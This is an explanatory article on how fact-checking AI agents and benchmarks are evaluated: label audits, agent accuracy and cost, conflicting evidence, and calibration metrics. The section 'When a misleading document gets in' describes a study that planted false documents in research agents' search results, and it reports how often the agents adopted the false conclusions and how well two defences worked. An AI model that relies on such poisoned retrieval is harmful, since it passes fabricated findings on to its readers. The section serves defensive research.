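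Of the 621 claims, 143 were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew. They made 120 of these by inserting an error into a claim from the reports. One alteration swapped the attributions of two findings about antibiotic resistance in soil, and another changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The other 23 were narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

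Working alone, the specialists were right on 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 were false, though the specialists had no way of knowing that. At least 33 of their 56 errors were false claims they accepted, since only 23 claims were true.

The result also depends on how long the specialists spent. The full benchmark has 944 claims, including 323 about computer science that the researchers' own annotators checked, and it took just over 400 expert-hours to build. That is about 25 minutes per claim for all rounds together, so few claims can have received hours of attention. With unlimited time, specialists could probably score well above 60.8%. The result is still a reason to be cautious about reference labels, because dataset builders seldom give annotators longer than this.

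### Settling disputes before scoring

Huang and colleagues' remedy, *audit-then-score*, treats the labels as provisional. It works as follows:

1. Specialists label every claim and give their reasons.
2. An agent checks the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor, in this case the specialist, compares the two sets of reasons and changes the label if the agent's are stronger.
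4. The researchers score the agent against the revised labels, which then become the starting point for the next agent.

They ran this with three successively stronger agents. The "four rounds" in their headline result are one unaided round and three audits.

| Round | Agent whose disagreements the specialists reviewed | Specialists' accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing their attention |
|---|---|---|---|
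| 0 | none | 60.8% | 621 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

The specialists used their own judgement rather than deferring to the agents. In the first audit, they and the agent disagreed about 63 of the hidden claims. The specialists accepted 32 of the agent's 40 correct challenges and rejected 19 of its 23 wrong ones. If they had adopted all the agent's verdicts, their accuracy would have been 73%, about eight points lower than it was.

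The procedure can't correct an error that the specialist and the agent share, because no dispute arises. There were 16 such errors among the hidden claims in the first audit, and they could only be found when a later agent disagreed. Some of the improvement may also come simply from rechecking the claims. The study had no comparison group that rechecked its labels without an agent, so we can't tell how much.

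### How DeepFact-Eval checks a sentence

DeepFact-Eval, the agent in the last two audits, first reads the whole report to work out what a sentence means in context. It then writes up to five search queries that approach the claim from different directions, runs them through Google and has a smaller model summarise the documents.

Summaries tend to leave out the details that decide specialist claims, so the agent next writes follow-up questions for each document and looks for the answers in the text. If the evidence is still insufficient, it repeats the process once. Finally, it labels the sentence supported, inconclusive or contradictory and explains why. It labels the whole sentence contradictory if the evidence contradicts even one detail.

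For scoring, Huang and colleagues counted "inconclusive" and "contradictory" as "unsupported". The table shows results on the revised benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, with every checker running on GPT-4.1 (April 2025). Precision and recall are for the label "supported".

| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
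| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims at a time | 77.9% | 78.5% | 88.2% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

DeepFact-Eval beat SAFE by 27.5 points and GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, by 14.3. Calling every claim supported would have scored about 59%, more than SAFE did. SAFE, which was built for simple facts, judges claims from search snippets and tends to reject a claim when the snippets don't contain the answer. GPT-Researcher accepted nearly every true claim but also roughly seven in ten of the unsupported ones, apparently because it treated a source on the right topic as support. Deeper searching raised its cost to $0.28 per claim without improving its accuracy.

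At $1.16 per claim, checking a report with 100 claims would cost $116, or $21 if the agent checked them in groups of ten. Human checking would cost about $13 per claim, for 25 minutes at the outside specialists' average pay of $30 an hour. Huang and colleagues don't report how long the agent took, but they say the computation it needs limits its use in real time.

These costs use OpenAI's prices from December 2025, and the models are old as of late 2026. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 (August 2025) raised accuracy from 83.4% to 87.2%, so current models would probably do better still. The benchmark may not be able to measure how much better, because a perfect checker would score only about 91% if the labels on ordinary claims are about as reliable as the specialists' final verdicts on the hidden ones.

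### Does the benchmark favour its own agent?

DeepFact-Eval had an advantage over most of the competing systems because specialists had reviewed its objections to the labels in two of the three audits. Among the others, only SmolAgents had its objections reviewed. If GPT-Researcher or SAFE correctly disagreed with a label, the benchmark counted its verdict as an error, and nobody reviewed the disagreement. Any wrong objection from DeepFact-Eval that a specialist had accepted also became part of the labels, so the benchmark counted DeepFact-Eval as correct if it repeated the mistake.

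Huang and colleagues held no further audits because none of the rivals beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. This is good evidence that its lead is real, since no agent influenced those answers. The size of the lead is less certain because it comes from only 15 reports. Resampling them gives a 95% interval of 7 to 23 points for the lead over GPT-Researcher, and that interval doesn't account for any bias in the labels.

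The scores also call for caution because 120 of the roughly 255 unsupported claims in the final test are altered claims, so the scores partly measure how well a checker spots planted errors. The researchers modelled these errors on mistakes that real systems make, but natural errors could be easier or harder to find. About 27% of the unaltered claims were unsupported, and the proportion in whole reports is probably lower because the sample favoured doubtful claims.

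DeepFact-Eval has also been tested on older datasets, whose labels it did not help write. On 188 claims from SciFact, its verdicts matched the dataset's labels 84.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues then reviewed the 29 disagreements and raised the accuracy estimate to 94.7%, partly by extrapolating from the cases that experts could resolve. This review could only raise the score, because it left out verdicts that agreed with the labels, and those counted as correct even where the label was wrong.

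A blind check on another dataset, ExpertQA, is more persuasive. Experts who saw neither the original label nor the agent's verdict agreed with the agent on 28 of 30 disputed claims. But the experts could use language models, so their judgements weren't fully independent of AI.

This concern will grow if agents take over the auditing, as Huang and colleagues plan for most future updates. They intend to keep the hidden claims as a check and to bring specialists back whenever more than 5% of the labels have changed. These checks should catch a decline in overall accuracy, but they could miss a gradual drift towards the sources and style of argument that one family of models tends to use.

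### Unknown and conflicting evidence

Two other benchmarks rank report-writing systems by using agents to check their reports. Both cover statements with and without references, but they differ from DeepFact-Bench in how they treat unsettled claims.

| Benchmark | Not enough evidence | Sources disagree | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Bench | inconclusive | inconclusive, unless one side is clearly stronger | counts as unsupported |
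| DeepResearchEval | unknown | no separate label | lowers the report's score |
| MiroEval | unknown | conflict | lowers the report's score |

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an agent running on GPT-5-mini to check 900 reports that nine commercial systems had written between August and November 2025. The agent labelled each statement right, wrong or unknown, and a report's score was the share labelled right. Every system had more unknown statements than wrong ones, so the scores depend heavily on how unknown statements are counted. The last column below leaves them out.

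| System | Right per report | Wrong | Unknown | Right, of all statements | Right, of settled statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 58.9% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.8 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 60.7% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76.4% | 91.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 76.6% | 94.1% |
| Manus | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82.3% | 95.5% |

Neither percentage is clearly right, because an "unknown" may mean that the report made something up or that a small model could not verify a true but obscure claim. Leaving these statements out would reward a system for inventing claims that nobody can trace, but counting them as errors would penalise the report for the checker's limitations.

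The checker also didn't always follow its own definitions. Its instructions reserve "unknown" for statements that are partly correct and partly unverifiable, and "wrong" for those that contain something inaccurate. One report stated that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips without the most advanced equipment and had then mass-produced 5-nanometre ones. The checker confirmed the first part and found no reliable confirmation of the second, but labelled the statement "wrong" instead of "unknown".

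Four experts labelled 80 statements and agreed with the checker on 73%, counting "wrong" and "unknown" as the same verdict. Another expert, assisted by GPT-5.2, then reviewed 20 disagreements and sided with the checker in 70%. In one, the checker had detected that a report gave the computing time used to train a model as 2,788 million hours instead of 2.788 million.

Some of the reviewer's rulings are debatable. One claim was that a basic AI triage system costs $50,000 to $200,000. The checker found three websites with different ranges and answered "unknown". The reviewer called this too strict because a source gave the exact figures. But the only quoted passage with those figures seems to come from the report being checked, in which case it isn't independent evidence for the claim.

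*MiroEval* (2026), from the AI company MiroMind, builds on this method and adds the label "conflict", which applies when sources, such as a file supplied with the task and the web, point to different conclusions. The published figures include conflicts only for the 30 tasks that come with files such as spreadsheets. On those tasks, conflicts account for roughly 2% to 5% of each system's statements. Because the label doesn't indicate which source is right, a report that corrects an error in a spreadsheet can lose as much credit as one that repeats the error.

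The choice of checking model matters more than these conflicts. When MiroMind replaced GPT-5-mini with Gemini 3 Flash, the factual scores of six systems rose by 6.0 to 11.7 points, though their order stayed the same. The scores are therefore better for comparing systems than for estimating how much of a report is true. MiroMind's own system came first overall, while OpenAI's had the best factual score on text-only tasks, at 83.3%. Five people ranked ten systems on a sample of tasks and largely agreed with MiroEval's overall order, but they judged whole reports and didn't test the verdicts on individual statements.

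### When a misleading document gets in

All these checkers rely on a wide enough search turning up mostly sound evidence. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it doesn't, by planting false documents among the search results of two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker. The study ran each agent with three language models on 100 research questions.

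Each question had its own false conclusion, which the researchers manually confirmed was false. For example, one question was how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The planted documents recommended a feature of the chemistry program Gaussian that doesn't exist and backed it with an invented review in *Nature Catalysis*. A report counted as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

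No report reached the false conclusion without planted documents. On average, 54.7% did with one planted document and 61.0% with three. Adding more than three made no consistent difference, nor did changing their position in the search results. Their appearance mattered more, as documents written like academic papers misled the agents 61.0% of the time and social media posts with the same message 37.5%. Timing had the largest effect, with documents misleading the agents 40.5% of the time when they arrived at the start of the research and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report.

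The language models could recognise these documents as false when asked to check them. Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models with web search all identified as misleading, and three of those five also ran the agents. A model evidently examines a document less critically when it is gathering evidence than when it has been told to check that document. This is mildly encouraging for fact-checking, where the model is told to check the claim itself. But a fact-checking agent also has to rely on some of the documents it reads, and a planted one could mislead it in the same way.

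With up to three documents planted, the agents retrieved at least one in 72% to 98% of tasks. Nobody knows how often agents meet comparable documents on the open web, so the 54.7% isn't an estimate of how often they go wrong in ordinary use. The example of the imaginary software feature is also hard because, as with the claim about vaccines and sharks in the previous section, nobody has published a denial. An agent would have to consult the program's manual and notice that the feature is missing.

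Google's Gemini Deep Research also adopted the false conclusion, in 27% of reports with one planted document and 54% with three. The researchers had to supply these documents as local files instead of search results, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for the open-source agents. Gemini was much more sensitive than those agents to who appeared to have published the documents. When all three seemed to come from obscure sources, it was misled only 8% of the time.

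Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. One was an instruction to treat everything as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources confirmed it. The other was a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim and corrected it, which is essentially automated fact-checking.

| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion, range across three models |
|---|---|
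| None | 60% to 76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37% to 57% |
| Claim-by-claim check afterwards | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

Both defences helped with every model, but results varied widely. For the weakest model, Intern-S1-Pro, the two together worked less well than either one alone, likely because the second agent searched the same contaminated collection and could find the planted documents again and take them as confirmation. A checker with a different search engine or a collection of vetted sources might do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

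## How is calibration measured?

A checker is more useful if it indicates which of its verdicts to doubt. *Confidence* is the probability a system assigns to its verdict being right, and *calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated system gives verdicts at 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. To measure calibration, researchers have to get a confidence value from the model and then compare it with the reference labels, and both steps can go wrong.

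### Getting a number out of the model

| Method | How it produces a number | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | reads the probability the model gave to the words of its verdict | access to those probabilities |
| Stated confidence | asks the model for a percentage | only a text interface |
| Agreement | runs the check several times and counts how often the verdict recurs | several runs per claim |
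| Hedging words | converts words such as "probably" into a percentage | data on how people understand those words |

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. For a true/false verdict, a program can read these probabilities at the point where the verdict goes. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the variants of each word, such as "True" with and without a leading space. If the variants of "true" have a total probability *t* and those of "false" a total *f*, the confidence in the likelier verdict is

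confidence = max(*t*, *f*) / (*t* + *f*)

With *t* = 0.72 and *f* = 0.08, that is 90%. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) generally uses the difference between the two totals instead. The difference can rank verdicts, but it isn't a probability of being right, because it is 0 when the model is evenly split, even though a random guess between the two verdicts would be right half the time.

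Longer answers have many tokens, so researchers usually average the token probabilities. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the probabilities of all *n* tokens and takes the *n*th root, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. The result still depends partly on how predictable the wording is. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared all four methods on open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Token probabilities were the best calibrated when the models picked an option by its letter, but did worse than hedging words when the models answered in their own words.

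The token score also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Because the answers were the same, at most one of these scores could match their accuracy. Many commercial providers don't reveal token probabilities.

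Any chatbot can be asked to state its confidence as a percentage, but the answer may not be very informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Larger models do better, but their figures still shift with the wording of the request. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash rate the same 99 answers again after rewording the request without changing its meaning. The new wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across a cut-off of 80% confidence.

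A result from Kim and Kang is more worrying for fact-checking, where the model has to rate someone else's statement. They gave open models a correct answer and a plausible wrong answer to the same question. On average, the models' confidence was only 5.6 points higher for the correct answer. They were less confident in the correct answer in 22% of the pairs and equally confident in both answers in 46%. The models were small, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and did not use search.

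Agreement between repeated runs measures confidence without asking the model how confident it is. If a system checks a claim ten times and answers "refuted" in eight of them, its confidence is 80%. This works with closed models but multiplies the cost. Ten runs of DeepFact-Eval, the research agent from the previous section, would cost $11.60 per claim, almost as much as the human check. Fewer runs give a cruder figure, since three runs can only produce 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

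Agreement also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Meyer and colleagues took three extra samples per question, and all three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. If a checker reuses the same search results, a misleading document will probably influence every run.

Wang and colleagues try to detect weak knowledge by having the model explain a claim twice, once assuming that it is true and once assuming that it is false. Another model then measures how far the explanations contradict each other. In their example, the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model that has learned the correct answer well should mention Canberra both times. But a model that has learned a wrong answer equally well may be just as consistent.

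Readers see hedging words, but they interpret them differently. Terranova and colleagues had people mark the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase seemed to express, and the average range in English was 23 points wide. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected five ratings for each of 10,000 hedged answers. Only 1,622 answers had at least three ratings close to what was typical for the intended level of confidence, though careless raters may account for some of the spread. Using published averages can limit this noise. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its values from a meta-analysis of 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite".

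Studies differ on which method is best. Tao, Dong and colleagues tested 80 models and found that hedging words did better than both token probabilities and stated percentages, whereas Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities did best on multiple-choice questions. Differences in prompts may explain part of the disagreement. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and dataset that Kim and Kang tested, changing the text before the answer reversed which was better calibrated, token probabilities or stated percentages. A calibration figure therefore applies only to a model used with a particular prompt and method.

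### Two hundred verdicts

Suppose a checker has given 200 verdicts at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 82 | 82% | +13 points |
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% | +5 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | −5 points |
| All (average 83.5%) | 200 | 153 | 76.5% | +7 points |

A *reliability diagram* plots each group's accuracy against its confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal, where

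P(verdict is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*

Here the checker was overconfident at 95% and 80%, where the points lie below the diagonal, and underconfident at 60%, where the point lies above it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the diagram doesn't show how many verdicts each point represents. A point far from the diagonal may represent only a few verdicts, so a good diagram also gives the counts.

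*Expected calibration error* reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with larger groups counting for more. If group *k* has *nₖ* of the *n* verdicts, accuracy *aₖ* and average confidence *cₖ*, then

expected calibration error = Σ (*nₖ* / *n*) × |*aₖ* − *cₖ*|

For the 200 verdicts, the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.09. The overall difference between confidence and accuracy is only 0.07, because underconfidence at 60% offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere. Expected calibration error ignores the direction of each gap, so gaps in different groups can't offset each other, but a reader also can't tell from the 0.09 whether the checker was overconfident or underconfident.

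### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this score in 1950 for weather forecasts. It needs no groups. Each verdict has a confidence *cᵢ* and an outcome *oᵢ*, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1 / *n*) × Σ (*cᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

A correct verdict stated with 95% confidence adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the sum, and an incorrect one adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The average over the 200 verdicts, which is the system's score, is about 0.185. Lower is better, and a system that always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25. A system gets its best expected score by stating the true probability that it is right, so exaggerating its confidence doesn't help.

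The score mixes calibration with other qualities, but it can be separated into parts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives them by starting with a single group. The average score in a group with accuracy *a* and confidence *c* is

*a*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *a*)*c*² = (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

For the verdicts at 95%, the right-hand side is 0.0169 + 0.1476. The first term is the penalty for saying 95% when the accuracy was 82%. The second would remain even if the checker had said 82%, because some of those verdicts would still be wrong. Averaging over all the groups, and writing *A* for overall accuracy, gives three parts:

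Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

| Part | Formula | 200 verdicts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | *A*(1 − *A*) | 0.1798 | how mixed the right and wrong verdicts are overall |
| Resolution | Σ (*nₖ* / *n*)(*aₖ* − *A*)² | 0.0042 | how much accuracy differs between the groups |
| Miscalibration | Σ (*nₖ* / *n*)(*cₖ* − *aₖ*)² | 0.0097 | how far confidence is from accuracy |

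Resolution is the only part for which a higher value is better. Many papers call miscalibration "reliability", which is confusing because a high value is bad. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) point out in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* that this decomposition is exact only when confidence takes a limited set of values, as it does here.

### Telling good verdicts from bad

A reader with time to recheck only a few verdicts needs the wrong ones to have the lowest confidence. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

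AUROC = P(*c* of right > *c* of wrong) + ½ P(*c* of right = *c* of wrong)

Pairing each of the 153 right verdicts with each of the 47 wrong ones gives 7,191 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 3,008 pairs, and 2,515 are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (3,008 + 1,257.5) / 7,191, or 0.59, where random confidence would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. This checker's confidence is thus only slightly better than random for deciding which verdicts to recheck, which its calibration error of 0.09 doesn't show.

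The measures respond differently to two changes to the checker. The first, called recalibration, replaces the stated confidences of 95%, 80% and 60% with the accuracy observed in each group. The second has the checker state its average accuracy, 76.5%, as its confidence in every verdict.

| | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original checker | 0.09 | 0.185 | 0.59 |
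| States 82%, 75% or 65% | 0 | 0.176 | 0.59 |
| Always states 76.5% | 0 | 0.180 | 0.50 |

The checker that always says 76.5% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in choosing which verdicts to trust. It even beats the original on the Brier score, because the original loses more through miscalibration than it gains through resolution. Recalibration removes that loss but leaves AUROC unchanged, since it doesn't alter the order of the verdicts. A paper that reports only a low calibration error may therefore be describing a system that can't recognise its own mistakes. (The zeros in the table are also flattering, because the new figures come from the same 200 verdicts that they are tested on.)

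### Bins, sample size and wrong labels

The checker in the example uses only three confidence levels, but token probabilities can take any value. Researchers therefore have to sort the verdicts into ranges, or bins, and the result depends on which bins they choose. With two bins, divided at 50%, all 200 verdicts would fall into the same one, and expected calibration error would drop from 0.09 to 0.07.

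Reliability diagrams can be even more sensitive to the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one summer's daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins and got drastically different diagrams. Their method determines the bins from the data, merging neighbouring groups wherever accuracy would otherwise fall as confidence rises. In the example, accuracy already rises from 65% to 75% to 82%, so the three groups would not be merged.

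Small samples make calibration look worse than it is. Chance moves each group's measured accuracy away from its true value, and expected calibration error counts deviations in either direction as error. With the example's group sizes, a checker perfectly calibrated at 95%, 80% and 60% would still show an average error of about 0.03. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 bins each time. The standard method systematically reported large errors. Bins with equal numbers of predictions were less biased than bins of equal width.

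More bins give a more detailed picture but leave fewer verdicts in each. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a proposal to increase the number of bins in proportion to the cube root of the number of verdicts, so eight times as many verdicts would mean only twice as many bins.

The standard error of a group's accuracy helps show whether a gap could be due to chance. For a true accuracy *p* and *nₖ* verdicts, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *nₖ*). If the true accuracy were 60%, the standard error for 40 verdicts would be 7.7 points, so the observed five-point gap could easily be chance. So could the gap at 80%, where the standard error is 5.2 points. At 95% it is 2.2 points, so the 13-point gap can't plausibly be chance.

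However, bad labels could also explain this result. As calculated in an earlier section, a system that is right 95% of the time would match only 81.5% of the reference labels if 15% of the labels were wrong. The results for this group were almost exactly that, so a perfectly calibrated checker could have produced them. Meyer and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They manually reviewed every answer marked wrong, corrected seven and dropped one disputed question, which raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 90.9% and Sonnet's from 88% to 91.9%. The models also looked considerably better calibrated afterwards. But they reviewed only the apparent errors, so any wrong answers that had been marked right stayed in the data.

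### Easy and hard claims in one figure

Suppose that 60 of the 100 verdicts at 95% were about simple claims and 40 about claims that need research.

| Verdicts given at 95% | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 60 | 58 | 97% |
| Claims that need research | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Together | 100 | 82 | 82% |

The pooled gap is 13 points, but the gap is 35 points on the claims where a reader most needs help. Recalibrating the checker's confidence to 82% would eliminate the pooled gap, but the checker would still be 22 points too confident about those claims and would now be too cautious about simple ones.

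Calibration can differ greatly between kinds of question. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of GPT-4o's token-based confidence on two sets of questions. Expected calibration error was 0.090 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.277 on TruthfulQA, which is built around misconceptions. A single figure for both sets would depend mostly on how many questions came from each.

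For the same reason, a correction may stop working when the mix of claims changes. Guo and colleagues state that the usual recalibration methods assume the verdicts used to fit the correction come from the same distribution as those it is applied to. This assumption can easily fail in fact-checking, for example during an election or a war. If 80 of the next 100 verdicts given with 95% confidence were about claims that need research, only about 67 would be right, and the corrected figure of 82% would be 15 points too high.

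Calibration training doesn't necessarily remove the gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model's confidence, averaged over repeated answers, had a calibration error of 0.176 on questions like those used in training and 0.305 on unfamiliar ones. Calibration training reduced these errors to 0.097 and 0.182, which left the error nearly twice as large on unfamiliar questions. Changing the prompt can also worsen calibration. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token scores under one prompt did not carry over to another.

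### More than two labels, and "not enough evidence"

With AVeriTeC's four labels, the simplest approach is to look only at the verdict the system chose. Among claims it labels "refuted" with 85% confidence, the reference label should be "refuted" 85% of the time. All the formulas above work unchanged, but they don't measure how the system divided the remaining 15% among the other three labels.

Brier's original version of the score adds up the squared differences for every label, so it runs from 0 to 2. Suppose the correct label is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" and two systems both give "refuted" 60%. The first puts the remaining 40% on the correct label, and the second puts it on "supported". If only the chosen verdict counts, both score 0.6², or 0.36. On the full version, the first scores 0.72 and the second 1.52. The full version still ignores the order of the labels, so on PolitiFact's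 scale, calling a true claim "mostly true" scores the same as calling it "pants on fire" with the same confidence.

Calibration can also differ between labels. A checker may be well calibrated when it predicts "refuted" but badly overconfident when it predicts "not enough evidence", and an average over all claims will mostly reflect the more common label. Measuring calibration separately for each label would reveal this, but AVeriTeC's development set has only 35 "not enough evidence" claims, which is too few for a precise estimate.

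"Not enough evidence" also complicates measurement because it can mean two things. In FEVER and AVeriTeC, it is a label that can be right or wrong, so a system can be 90% confident in it and researchers can score it like any other. In a test where every claim is either true or false, it is an *abstention*, which means the system declines to call the claim true or false, so the answer cannot match any reference label.

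Researchers score abstentions differently. Yang counts an "uncertain" verdict as wrong but keeps its stated confidence when computing expected calibration error, and treats it as a 50% probability in the Brier score. Tao, Yeh and colleagues leave refusals out of the calibration error but give them a confidence of 0 when computing AUROC.

These choices can affect the measured error more than the choice of model does. Suppose the example's checker had answered "uncertain" on the 40 claims at 60%. Leaving those claims out gives an expected calibration error of 0.10 over the remaining 160. Counting them as wrong at 60% confidence doubles the error to 0.20, and penalises the checker more the more confident it is that the evidence is inadequate. Leaving abstentions out seems fairer for judging how far to trust the verdicts a system does give. But a system could then improve its score by declining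 every difficult claim, so the result should be reported with the *coverage*, the share of claims on which the system committed to a verdict, which would be 80% here.

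## Does stated confidence match how often verdicts are right?

When asked how sure they were of their verdicts, models from 2024 and 2025 usually gave answers that were too high for their accuracy, in some tests by more than 30 points. Direct measurements on newer models are scarce, though the next section describes a test of GPT-5.4 on 95 claims. Most other recent evidence is indirect, and the most encouraging part comes from forecasting contests.

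### Confidence stated in words

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues compared stated confidence with their own measure, Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without search. The claims came from SciFact, HoVER (where checking a claim means combining several facts) and FELMWK (which mixes encyclopedic claims with others about the wider world). The table shows expected calibration error for examples the paper highlights, so the measure's typical gain over stated confidence may be smaller.

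| Claims | Model | Stated confidence | Wang and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.235 | 0.129 |
| FELMWK | not named | 0.344 | 0.240 |
| HoVER | GPT-4o mini | 0.394 | 0.208 |

Even the better figures are poor. An error of 0.208 means that confidence and accuracy still differ by about 21 points on average.

The measure combines the two signals introduced in the previous section. *Certainty* is normally the difference between the probabilities of "true" and "false". *Consistency* depends on how far the model's explanations conflict when it assumes that the claim is true and when it assumes that it is false:

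consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction

Combining the two harmonically gives

confidence = 2 × certainty × consistency / (certainty + consistency)

If certainty is 0.9 and consistency is 0.3, confidence is 0.45, below their simple average of 0.60. Confidence is therefore high only when both certainty and consistency are high.

The certainty and consistency measures can both be misleading. If the model's two most likely next words both mean "true", the method sets certainty to 1 regardless of their probabilities. For example, if a model gives "True" 30%, "true" 26%, "False" 25% and "false" 19%, it favors true by only 56% to 44%, but its certainty would be 1 instead of 0.12. Consistency can also be high because the explanations are too vague to contradict each other.

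It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better information. The models were overconfident, so almost any method that lowered the numbers would have reduced the error. Wang and colleagues compared their measure with stated confidence and with each signal alone, but not with a scaled-down version of stated confidence.

### Using confidence to decide when to search

The two signals also determine what the checker does next.

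| Certainty | Consistency | Likely situation | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model knows the answer | Answers without searching |
| High | Low | The model is overconfident | Searches for evidence on the points where its explanations contradict each other most |
| Low | High | The model lacks a fact | Works out what is missing and searches for that |
| Low | Low | The claim is unfamiliar or confusing | Searches repeatedly, reviewing the evidence each time, until it has enough |

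This avoids searches on easy claims and directs searches on the others at a specific gap. However, Wang and colleagues based the cut-offs between "high" and "low" on the distribution of scores, not on a target accuracy. The model is more confident about claims in the top row than about other claims, but it can still be wrong about them. If it has firmly learned a misconception, the checker will never search for the evidence that would correct it.

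The new system generally outperformed its closest competitor, FIRE, an earlier system that also decides when to search. With GPT-4o, it scored an F1 of 0.76 on HoVER's false claims, compared with 0.66 for FIRE, and it also led on the other two datasets. But FIRE did better on SciFact's false claims with GPT-4o mini and the small model Mistral-7B, and on HoVER's false claims with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two systems also search in different ways, so better confidence estimates may not be the only reason for the gains.

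### Correcting confidence afterwards

If a model is predictably overconfident, developers can correct its stated confidences without changing the model. In *temperature scaling*, they convert each confidence *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), and raise the odds to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is a constant fitted on questions with known answers. With *T* = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%, and 60% becomes 55%. *Platt scaling* fits two constants instead of one, so it can also shift every confidence up or down.

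Abbasli and colleagues tested both corrections in August 2026, along with a method that scores an answer claim by claim. GPT-4o mini splits the answer into statements of at most 15 words. Each statement gets a confidence based on a separate check, on how often it recurs when the model answers again, or on a mixture of the two. The researchers then fit a correction to these confidences. They also tested cross-examination, an older method that questions the model about its answer to expose contradictions.

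They used the trivia and misconception questions mentioned earlier (TriviaQA and TruthfulQA), not claims from fact-checkers. The results below are for GPT-4o.

| Method | Calibration error, trivia | AUROC, trivia | Calibration error, misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.090 | 0.765 | 0.277 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.096 | 0.765 | 0.118 |
| Platt scaling | 0.232 | 0.765 | 0.366 |
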